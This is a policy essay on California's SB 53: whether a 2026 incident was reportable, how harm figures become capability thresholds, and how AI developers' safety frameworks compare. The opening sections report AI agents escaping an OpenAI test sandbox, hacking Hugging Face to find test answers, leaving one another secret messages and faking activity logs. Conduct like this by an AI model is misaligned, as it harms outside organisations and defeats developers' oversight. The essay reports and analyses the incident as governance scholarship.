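The definitions had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment with the usual safety filters switched off. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and act on their own, escaped onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to OpenAI's test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, and nobody was injured.

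The breach fits two of the three routes. It was a cyberattack, and although OpenAI's staff had told the models to hack, nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face or was supervising them as they did it. The agents also evaded OpenAI's control. But the harm was far too small to meet the statute's definition of a catastrophe.

It may still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because that definition concerns what a model might do in future. Agents that can break into one company unaided might be able to damage many companies at once, and OpenAI has to consider this when it assesses its models.

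Anthropic's incidents were also cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but it is much harder to call them evasion of control. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 140,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. According to Guru, these models hadn't escaped from anything. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet, and the models believed they were still inside the exercise.

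Since the Hugging Face breach caused no injury and no loss near a billion dollars, OpenAI had to report it only if it fell into the deception category. Arnold and Llerena examined the elements of that category in July and found each uncertain.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might equally have used every available means to solve the task. The evidence of deception has grown since then. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking logs looks very much like subverting a developer's monitoring.

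The statute also exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* applies this exception to OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading is better because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skill.

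Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining element, that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model increase what it could do, and that an incident with no injuries and little financial loss is far from mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. This is a fair point, but it gives a lot of weight to the harm that occurred, while the element concerns what the incident demonstrates about future harm.

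Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean ...*, quoted several experts who thought the models had probably reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own framework. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, added that the framework's wording left room for dispute. If the models had reached that level, OpenAI would struggle to maintain that the breach demonstrated no material increase in catastrophic risk.

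The facts known since August support a reasonable but by no means certain case that OpenAI had a duty to report the breach. Arnold and Llerena also object to the design of the category, because a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it until somebody has investigated, and the purpose of reporting is to produce that kind of information. The 15-day limit has the same problem. It starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the text doesn't settle whether that means the day it learns of a break-in or the day it learns that the logs were false.

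### Whether California received a report

Cal OES said the law didn't require a report. Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, told the August hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53 and that the state had learned of the incidents through voluntary public disclosure. He didn't explain which part of the definition he had applied. Neither he nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned the deception category in their exchange, which took place before METR published its findings about the faked logs. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson correctly told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but that doesn't show that this incident was exempt.

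OpenAI hasn't taken a clear position on the legal question. At the hearing, Lindsay declined to give a definite legal classification while the company was still investigating. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI ever filed a report under SB 53. Snow's remark about voluntary disclosure suggests it hadn't done so by 10 August. But when Bauer-Kahan asked him whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports, he didn't say yes or no, and replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. The statute exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a filing could remain hidden. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed,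 which may show whether there were any.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A duty to report such conduct would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring proof of deception or catastrophic risk. California's November recommendations also include wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

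Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta has pursued OpenAI under other laws. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he issued a subpoena at the end of September, and the state sued on 16 November. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires 51 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. His office also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI had set up the test. A court could agree that the attack was foreseeable without finding that a catastrophe was foreseeable.

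## From a harm figure to a capability threshold

SB 53 and the RAISE Act specify how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic and how it must come about. A developer deciding whether to release a model works from test results, such as how many steps of a simulated break-in the model completed. To get from a harm figure such as "more than 50 people" to a level of ability that calls for extra safeguards, the developer has to assume who would attack, how often they would try, how much the model would help them, which safeguards would hold and how many people the attack would hurt. The statutes don't supply these assumptions, so two developers acting in good faith can derive very different thresholds from the same figure.

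### Harm, risk and capability thresholds

A harm threshold is a size of outcome, such as more than 50 casualties in one incident. A risk threshold adds a likelihood. For example, a developer might accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of such an incident. A capability threshold describes only what a model can do, without specifying casualties or odds.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) based its distinction between risk and capability thresholds on the practice of other industries. It observed that AI companies defined which models were too risky to release by what those models could do, and did not seem to limit the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept. A company can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk and comparing it with the limit, or indirectly, to help set its capability thresholds.

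California's definition of catastrophic risk is close to a risk threshold, but it is incomplete because it quantifies the severity of the harm and not its likelihood.

Developers use capability as a proxy for harm because they can test for it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making risk thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed one. This is sensible, but a capability threshold can be that specific and still be set at the wrong level. Evaluators may agree that a model solved 30 of 40 hacking puzzles without knowing whether such a model makes a billion-dollar attack likely.

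### The steps in between

Risk modelling is the usual name for filling this gap. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines it as detailed scenario building combined with risk estimation. For a chemical attack, a developer that worked through the whole chain would:

1. Choose a harm scenario, such as the release of a nerve agent in a railway station that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.
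2. Choose the attacker, who might be a chemistry graduate working alone or a small group with money and a laboratory.
3. Estimate how many attempts such attackers make each year. The model may raise this number by making the project look feasible.
4. Estimate the success rate without the model and then with it, allowing for the safeguards that would be in place. The difference is the uplift.
5. Estimate how much harm a successful attack does, and how often it would exceed the statutory harm level.
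6. Decide whether the added risk is material.
7. Find the level of ability at which the added risk becomes material. This is the capability threshold.
8. Choose a test, and a score on it, to stand for that ability.

Most developers describe only part of this chain, and only qualitatively. According to METR, the developers' policies base capability thresholds on threat models, which are plausible pathways from a model to a catastrophe. A threat model can specify the scenario, the attacker and the capability without quantifying the intermediate steps.

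Some of those numbers depend little on the model. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers how wars that don't involve the great powers would change the attempt rate, success rate and severity of catastrophic terrorism. It concludes that more such wars would probably increase the expected harm, above all from biological attacks. A threshold that was low enough in a peaceful year could be too high after a war breaks out, even if the developer's models and tests stay the same.

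### A worked example

Suppose two developers assess the same model for the same attack. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 1 |
| Success rate without the model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Success rate with the model | 1% | 0.2% |
| Successful attacks per year without the model | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Successful attacks per year with the model | 0.1 | 0.002 |
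| Successful attacks added per year | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Developer A expects the model to add one successful attack about every 11 years, and Developer B expects one every 1,000 years. Their estimates differ 90-fold for the same model under the same statute. The number of attempts accounts for a factor of ten, and the uplift (0.9 percentage points against 0.1) for a factor of nine.

Suppose both developers expect every successful attack to exceed 50 casualties, and both treat one extra attack per century as material. Developer A would have to treat the model as dangerous, and Developer B would not. From a baseline success rate of 0.1%, Developer A, which assumes ten attempts a year, would set its capability threshold at 0.2%, while Developer B, which assumes one, would set its threshold at 1.1%. A model that raised the success rate to 0.5% would cross Developer A's threshold and stay well below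 Developer B's.

The decision depends just as much on how large an increase in attacks the developers consider material. Both would act on this model if their threshold were one extra attack every 2,000 years, but neither would if it were one per decade.

The statutory figure of 50 casualties applies to a single incident, so it is a mistake to compare it with an annual average. If each successful attack hurt 200 people, Developer A would expect an average of 18 extra casualties a year, which is below 50. But it would also foresee a 9% chance each year of an incident with 200 casualties, which is above 50. Developers therefore need to estimate the likelihood of one large incident, which most published methods don't do because they estimate an annual average.

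### Estimates for cyberattacks

The simplest published work covers only the link from a test score to a success rate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that its designers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. Experts estimated the chance that a cybercrime group would succeed in developing and deploying malware with help from a model that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty. The baseline without a model was 25%. The experts thought that the models of the time might raise the chance of success by 5 to 10%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles could help much more.

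Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended this to the whole chain, up to expected damage, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that every necessary step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimated these for attackers who get no real help from AI, using past cases and threat reports. Then they estimated how each factor would change as models solved harder tasks in Cybench and in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.

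Nine of the 43 security experts the team approached estimated those changes for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value and a level of confidence, then estimated again after the group discussed the results. This took so much effort that the team used a language model for the other scenarios, prompting it to answer as five different security experts. The team then repeatedly drew random values from the resulting ranges to get a distribution of annual damage.

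The models available in late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, than about probabilities of success. This matters for setting a threshold because a developer's tests of its own model provide the least information about those quantities. The human experts also estimated much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The choice of estimators can therefore matter as much as the number of attempts does in the worked example.

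Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assumed that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, which suits a model anyone can download. A developer that trusts its filters would get lower figures from the same method.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do account for how people get access, and they come closest to starting from the statutory figure. Their formula for each kind of attack is:

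expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They add up the increase over ten kinds of attack and scale the total by how freely people can use the model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year if the public could use it freely through an online interface. To keep the increase below $1 billion a year, the developer's access controls and safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under free public use.

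Anterola and colleagues say that their inputs are their own illustrative assumptions, and they warn that $1 billion a year differs from SB 53's figure of $1 billion in one incident. About 73% of their total comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, where no single attack comes close to a billion dollars. The calculation may be a good reason to worry about the model, but it doesn't show that the model poses a catastrophic risk under the statute.

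The capability threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose does not follow from the calculation either. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. They say the threshold would stand even if the dollar estimates changed, because the jump from never finishing to sometimes finishing justifies it. That is a reasonable place for a warning line, but they based it on what models can do rather than deriving it from an amount of harm.

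A model that never finishes within the test's budget may finish with a larger one, so a developer that tests on a small budget has in effect raised its threshold. Anterola and colleagues also try to stop a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards, by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, though, the lower end is above zero as soon as a model finishes once, so one lucky run would still trigger the safeguards.

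The factors in these models also aren't independent. An AI model that writes good malware is probably good at hiding it as well. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes turning qualitative thresholds into measurable ones with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link each factor to the factors it depends on and attach probabilities to the links. This makes the dependencies explicit but requires many more estimates, since ten factors form 45 pairs that might be related. According to the paper, the first networks will probably answer fairly narrow questions. The method is still a research proposal, and a developer could not yet apply it without further work.

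### Estimates for biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the clearest published calculation of risk from a capability threshold, in this case the risk from engineered viruses. A model crosses the threshold if, in a randomised trial, it enables an additional 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and if an expert panel judges the attack plans it helps to write satisfactory.

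Righetti then estimated six quantities for attackers acting alone or in very small groups: how many people have the relevant background, what share could make a virus, how many would get past screening and the police, how many would try each year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill. Crossing the threshold raises the number of people able to carry out such an attack from about 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti also assumed that the help would double how often capable people without a biology doctorate attempt one.

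| Estimate for one year | Without the model's help | With it, and no further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The figures in brackets are 90% ranges. For the chance of an epidemic with the model's help, the top of the range is almost 90 times the bottom, about the same as the gap between the two imaginary developers. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the work and estimated the rise themselves, at 0.1% to 0.6%. Their middle estimates were close to Righetti's, and their ranges were also very wide.

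Other surveys have had similar results. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several named abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The 0.3% estimate is higher than Righetti's, as one would expect, since it covers every human cause and not just lone attackers.

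A large uplift in a test can also correspond to a much smaller increase in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* discusses a randomised trial that tested whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters predicted that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs, and the attacker may still lack the others.

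Anterola and colleagues explain this by dividing a biological attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection. If 999 of 1,000 attackers with perfect instructions would still fail at the hands-on stages, no amount of written advice can raise the overall success rate above 0.1%. But an attacker often has more than one way to complete a stage, and a risk model that allows for only one will underestimate the danger. Anterola and colleagues decided that the biological evidence was too limited to support any numerical threshold.

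### Where the developer's discretion lies

These estimates support an objection to letting developers choose capability thresholds based on a statutory harm figure. If a developer can choose the number of attempts, the uplift and the meaning of "material", those assumptions give it most of its freedom in setting the threshold, and the figure in the statute may constrain it very little.

The objection is largely right for epidemics. The lowest death toll in Righetti's range for an epidemic is 100,000, which is 2,000 times the statutory casualty figure. His estimates would be the same if California had kept the earlier figure of 100 people or chosen 5,000. A developer that wanted a high threshold could also justify one without saying anything false. If it set attempts, uplift and the chance of an epidemic each at a third of its central estimate, its result would be 27 times lower, and each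 choice on its own could look like ordinary caution about uncertain data.

The harm figure matters more for attacks whose expected harm is close to it. A developer that expects a chemical attack to cause 60 casualties has to include the attack, and one that expects 40 can leave it out. For these attacks, the estimate of harm determines whether the rest of the chain matters, and developers can partly check that estimate against past attacks.

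The main reply to the objection is that outsiders can challenge an assumption once the developer has written it down. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed numbers, unlike purely qualitative assessments, lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that predictions built on words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong. If Developer B publishes its table, a critic can ask why it expects only one attempt a year and cite police records showing six, which would not be possible if Developer B wrote only that its model offers no significant help.

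Writing down the assumptions also lets readers see when a disagreement about them makes no difference. In the worked example, the two thresholds correspond to success rates of 0.2% and 1.1%. A model that raises the rate to 0.15% is below both thresholds and one that raises it to 2% is above both, so the assumed number of attempts matters only for models in between. A developer could therefore publish the range of thresholds that plausible assumptions produce, and explain its choice of threshold only when a model falls within that range.

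There is a little evidence that sharing results and predictions narrows disagreement. After the forecasters in the laboratory study saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together, though they may have converged on the wrong answer.

It is less clear how far outsiders could check these assumptions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that nobody can yet validate such models in the normal way, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. Small changes in assumptions can produce large changes in the result. The models also cover only the scenarios somebody thought to include, so many probably give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing two safeguards but a poor basis for deciding that an AI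 model is safe.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because a full table of which steps most attackers fail at, and how much a model helps with each, would be useful to an attacker. Workshop participants favoured sharing the general structure widely and giving detailed scenarios and values only to trusted technical bodies. That is probably the right compromise on safety grounds, but the public would be unable to challenge the numbers that matter most.

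Assumptions also go out of date. Jackson and colleagues suggest that developers record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, and revise the assumption when something relevant happens, such as a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable model. A developer that revisited its assumptions only at SB 53's yearly review could rely on an outdated attempt rate for months.

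The larger weakness in the reply is that SB 53 doesn't require numbers. Jackson and colleagues point out that the law leaves the method of assessment largely undefined. A developer can describe its approach in a few paragraphs about threat models without stating how many attempts or how much uplift it assumed, and it may never have estimated either. The reply is a persuasive argument for writing the assumptions down, but a much weaker defence of SB 53, which lets developers leave them out.

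Police records can help estimate the number of attempts, trials the uplift, and past attacks the harm. But even complete documentation wouldn't settle whether one extra attack per century is a material risk. That is a judgement about how much danger the public should accept, and two developers who agreed on every other number could still disagree about it.

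## The harm levels written into developers' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, treats a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The corresponding figures in the law California enacted five months later are far lower, at more than 50 people and more than $1 billion.

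### The gap between OpenAI's figures and California's

OpenAI's "thousands" of people must mean at least 2,000, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars at least $200 billion. Those levels are about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's casualty level almost four times over but reach only a tenth of OpenAI's.

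The Tokyo subway attack and NotPetya would both fall short of OpenAI's level. Even if every moderately ill patient in Tokyo counted as gravely injured, the dead and gravely injured would total about 1,050. NotPetya caused a little over $10 billion in damage, about a twentieth of the amount required. The hijackings of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would qualify, but very few other terrorist attacks would.

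OpenAI's definition is wider than California's in some respects. It counts economic damage, not just property damage, so if a cyberattack closed a port, the delayed cargo and lost sales would count in full. It also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a year of AI-run scams that cost the world $300 billion would reach OpenAI's figure even if no single scam came near California's. But OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and losses that build up over a year may fail that test.

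OpenAI explains in a footnote that its other safety work addresses many lesser harms, and that it set a high threshold here so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This is a sensible way for a company to set its own priorities, but it works less well if the same thresholds must also identify models that could cause more than 50 deaths, as California's law requires.

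### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as the company's main security document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the revision to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the framework's highest level for hacking, "Critical". The company planned to bring its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together across training and release, but didn't propose a new definition of severe harm.

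OpenAI kept using the old framework while it worked on the revision. It rated Astra Critical under that framework on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports another such rating on 5 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage from training to release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replaced the April 2025 definition by early December.

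OpenAI adopted a lower harm figure in a different document, three months before it announced the rewrite. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is OpenAI's official framework for SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code of Practice. Its definition of systemic risk includes cases where a model plays a material part in a single incident that causes "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property losses.

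This is nearly California's definition, but OpenAI left out serious injuries, as the California committee staff did in their synopses. Read literally, the figure would not cover a gas attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200. The omission probably makes little legal difference, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including", which makes it an example rather than a limit, and elsewhere in the document commits to managing catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. But an employee who worked only from the figure could still fail to count serious injuries.

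OpenAI's framework covers more kinds of attack than California's statute. It includes cyberattacks in which the model helps human criminals, whereas the statute's provision on autonomous crime applies only when no person meaningfully oversees the attack. The framework also includes large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which the EU Code covers but California's statute doesn't.

The thresholds hardly changed. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but hasn't yet set any for manipulation. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of "High" and "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework almost exactly. The same is true for hacking, except that Tier 2 now also refers to substantial help for small organisations. OpenAI also kept its general description of a threshold as something that could "meaningfully increase risk of severe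 harm", although severe harm now starts at about a fortieth of the old casualty figure.

The old thresholds may already have been low enough to cover an attack with 51 victims, so they didn't need to change. Or the harm figure may have had little influence on where OpenAI set them. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, but the framework doesn't include the estimates, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

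### How other companies describe severe harm

Most companies describe the level of harm with adjectives, but OpenAI gives figures. Anthropic once did too, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe. In the table, the wording for Google DeepMind and the companies below it is what METR quoted in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, and the companies may have revised it since.

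| Document | Words or figures for the harm | One threshold | Written for SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Help that lets novices "create known biological or chemical threats" | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | "Greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" | The same | Yes, and for the EU Code |
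| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | "Catastrophic risks" | In version 2.2: "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons | No, voluntary |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Catastrophic risks under SB 53 | Tiers for hacking, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | "Severe harm" | Help that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Predates the law's start |
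| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | "Catastrophic outcome" | The model would "uniquely enable" a listed threat scenario | Predates the law's start |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Risk levels from low to critical | "Meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person making a known weapon | Predates the law's start |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use and loss of control | Scores on quantitative benchmarks | Predates the law's start |
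| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | "Severe public safety risks" | Ability to "guide malicious actors" in developing weapons | Predates the law's start |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | Threat models with illustrative capability levels | A non-expert "can synthesize a viable pandemic agent" | Predates the law's start |

Readers can compare OpenAI's voluntary figure with California's, but they can't compare California's with Google DeepMind's "severe", which has no number attached. An attack that kills 200 people would count as severe if the term means dozens of deaths, but not if it means thousands, so two Google DeepMind evaluators could disagree about such an attack without either misreading the policy.

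Microsoft argues, in a passage that METR quotes, that qualitative capability thresholds give it useful flexibility while the science of assessing these risks is still developing. This is a fair point about capabilities, since new models can do things that nobody thought to test for, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the level of harm vague. A company can decide that 200 deaths is a catastrophe without waiting for better tests.

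xAI's numbers don't fill the gap either. They measure test results and not casualties, and xAI describes them as thresholds that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little.

Some companies' frameworks include harms well below catastrophe. METR notes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks also address the risks of particular uses. Both cover unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's also covers child sexual exploitation and insecure computer code. Neither company's policy had the capability thresholds that METR found in nine others.

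### Whether a threshold for large harms catches smaller ones

OpenAI could reply that the gap between its voluntary figure and the statute's matters less than it seems. A threshold describes an ability, and the same ability can often cause both large and small harms. If a model crosses the threshold because it could help kill 5,000 people, the safeguards that follow also protect against someone who would use it to kill 200.

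The reply holds when the size of the harm depends on events after the model's contribution, but it fails when the smaller harm requires less capability than the larger one, because a model could then cause the smaller harm while staying below the threshold. OpenAI's High thresholds for weapons and for hacking illustrate both cases.

**The biological and chemical threshold.** A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose a model guides a novice through making a nerve agent, and the release kills 200 people. The model crossed the threshold when it became able to help make the agent. The number of deaths depends on the amount of the agent, its purity, the ventilation and how quickly ambulances arrive, but in this case OpenAI doesn't have to predict any of these to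 know that the model is at High.

OpenAI's thresholds work much less well if the attackers aren't novices. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, and the sarin they released in Tokyo was still impure. If a model had told them how to purify it, they might have caused several hundred serious casualties instead of about 50. The High threshold covers novices, and most of the Critical threshold covers experts who develop highly dangerous new agents. (The rest covers models that can make a biological weapon without human help.) Neither covers experts who use a known agent. Tier 1, the lowest tier in OpenAI's compliance document, includes models that lower barriers for experts, for example by troubleshooting common failures.

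An expert with a failed batch may need help with only one step, while a novice needs help with dozens, so a model too weak to coach a novice may still be able to rescue the expert's batch. SB 53 counts expert-level help with a chemical weapon no matter who receives it, provided that harm above the statutory figure is foreseeable. A developer that looked only at its High threshold could therefore miss a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A model that can rescue the batch may often be able to coach a novice too, however, in which case it reaches High anyway.

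Other companies' policies have a similar gap. The thresholds that METR quotes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered people with basic technical backgrounds and the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, but not a small group of skilled terrorists. Microsoft has a category for helping someone with a doctorate develop a known weapon, but rates it only medium.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for hacking if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI's examples are automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. The risk it associates with this threshold is more attacks of the kind that already happen. Few of those cause anywhere near hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the threshold is much lower than the company's definition of severe harm suggests.

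It could still miss a billion-dollar attack. NotPetya spread partly through a public Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed months before. It did so much damage because it reached so many computers, many of which lacked the fix. Suppose a model could write and release a similar program after a single instruction. If the property damage exceeded $1 billion, the attack would meet California's definition, since nobody would be supervising it. But computers without the fix are hardly "reasonably hardened", and the model wouldn't have discovered the flaw, so neither of OpenAI's examples fits.

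OpenAI could answer that these are only examples, and that a model able to do this alone has plainly removed a bottleneck. That is the better reading of the threshold. But the compliance document gives some support to the opposite view, because its Tier 1 includes models that materially help active attacks using known methods, even in campaigns against several organisations.

How one interprets the examples now makes little practical difference for OpenAI's most capable models. One of them first reached High for hacking in February 2026, according to Nolan, and GPT-6 Cyber has since reached Critical, so those models need the safeguards under any interpretation. The interpretation matters more for smaller, cheaper models that OpenAI might rate below High.

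The reply is weakest for companies that include the size of the harm in the threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons requires that the model add "expected harm at severe scale". If "severe" means thousands of deaths, a model that could help people kill 200 at a time might never reach it. Magic's example of a non-expert making a "viable pandemic agent" similarly leaves out nerve agents, which aren't contagious, and anthrax, which hardly spreads between people.

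Meta's critical threshold applied when a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which suggests that the attack couldn't happen without the model. California's definition requires only that the model would materially contribute. A model that greatly speeds up a group that could have made a weapon anyway would probably meet California's definition but not Meta's critical threshold. Meta's lower thresholds, high and moderate, depended on how much the model helped, so they might cover such a case.

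### A binding document beside a voluntary one

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a compliance document for regulators alongside an older voluntary policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for SB 53, on 19 December 2025. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, also covers other legal requirements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. When OpenAI published its compliance document, it said its voluntary Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

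SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (quoted in Kodama and Chen). OpenAI states that its framework for this purpose is the Frontier Governance Framework, so the Attorney General probably cannot use this provision to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

Some of OpenAI's firmest promises are in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches Critical for weapons or hacking, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The compliance document has no such rule. OpenAI promises there to apply "appropriate" mitigations and not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it doesn't specify those levels or tie safeguards to tiers. OpenAI also applies the document's assessment process to models used inside the company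 only "in some cases". This is a significant limit because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

OpenAI's enforceable legal framework thus has a lower harm figure than its voluntary policy but milder consequences. If OpenAI trained a Critical model further without specifying the safeguards, it would break its own policy but perhaps not its legal framework. If it released the model, the Attorney General would have to prove that the remaining risk exceeded a level OpenAI had never defined.

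The voluntary promises aren't always precise either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High standard for safeguards very vague and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough. In February 2026, OpenAI and outside safety experts disagreed about whether one of the framework's safeguards applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic's documents also overlap only in part. According to METR, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy covered models that could automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't mention that risk in its summary of the compliance framework, and SB 53 doesn't list it among the ways a catastrophe can occur. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on outside review of the company's risk reports. California could enforce a promise of outside review under the framework provision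 only if the compliance framework also included that promise.

There is a good argument for keeping two documents. If every sentence in a safety policy could cost a company up to $1 million, its lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the company thought it should do. A voluntary policy also lets a company try a new kind of safeguard before knowing whether it can keep to it.

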